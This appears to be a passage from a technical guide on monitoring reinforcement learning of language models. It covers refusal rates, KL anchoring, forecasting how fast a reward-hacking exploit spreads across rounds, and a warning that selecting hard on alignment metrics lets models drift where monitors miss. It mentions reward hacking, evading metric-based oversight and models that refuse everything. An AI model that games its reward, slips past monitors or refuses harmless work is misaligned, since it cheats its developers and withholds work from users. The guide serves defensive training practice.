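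- Refusals, on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that look similar. Ramé and colleagues warn that a loss of diversity can also leave a model refusing everything.
- Accuracy on hard prompts alone. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on mathematics without a KL term or gradient penalty, accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent between steps 250 and 1,000. Accuracy on the second-hardest group fell from 39.0 to 37.6.
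- The size of the gradient, which grew as reward hacking began in their run with a language model as judge.

The developer should also check that the KL term actually limits divergence from the anchor. In reinforcement learning, the reward and the KL penalty compete, and a larger β doesn't automatically produce a smaller divergence. *ANCHOR* (2026) checked this while moving robot policies from offline data to online practice. On all three tasks, an initial β of 2.0 gave a lower measured KL early in training than an initial β of 0.5, and the difference narrowed as the method reduced β.

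A developer can forecast when a known exploit will become more common than good responses. With plain resets, the log of the ratio of exploits to good responses rises by about the same amount each round. Suppose the exploit is 2.5 percent as common as good responses after round 5 and 18 percent as common after round 10. The log ratio has risen from −3.7 to −1.7, or 0.4 per round, so the exploit will overtake good responses in about four more rounds. The developer can use the same calculation to choose which earlier checkpoint to return to. Measuring a rate near 2 percent takes several hundred responses, which a program or a second model can usually check for the exploit.

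A metric becomes less useful for monitoring once developers select on it. *Will AI Systems Drift into Misalignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that if developers select too hard on a fixed set of alignment metrics, models drift in ways that those metrics miss. It compares this to a policy that learns to exploit a fixed reward model. Choosing the best of 50 checkpoints by the held-out judge is a mild form of the same selection. A developer can reserve another judge, preferably a small panel of people, for the final choice between the last policy and a few earlier ones.
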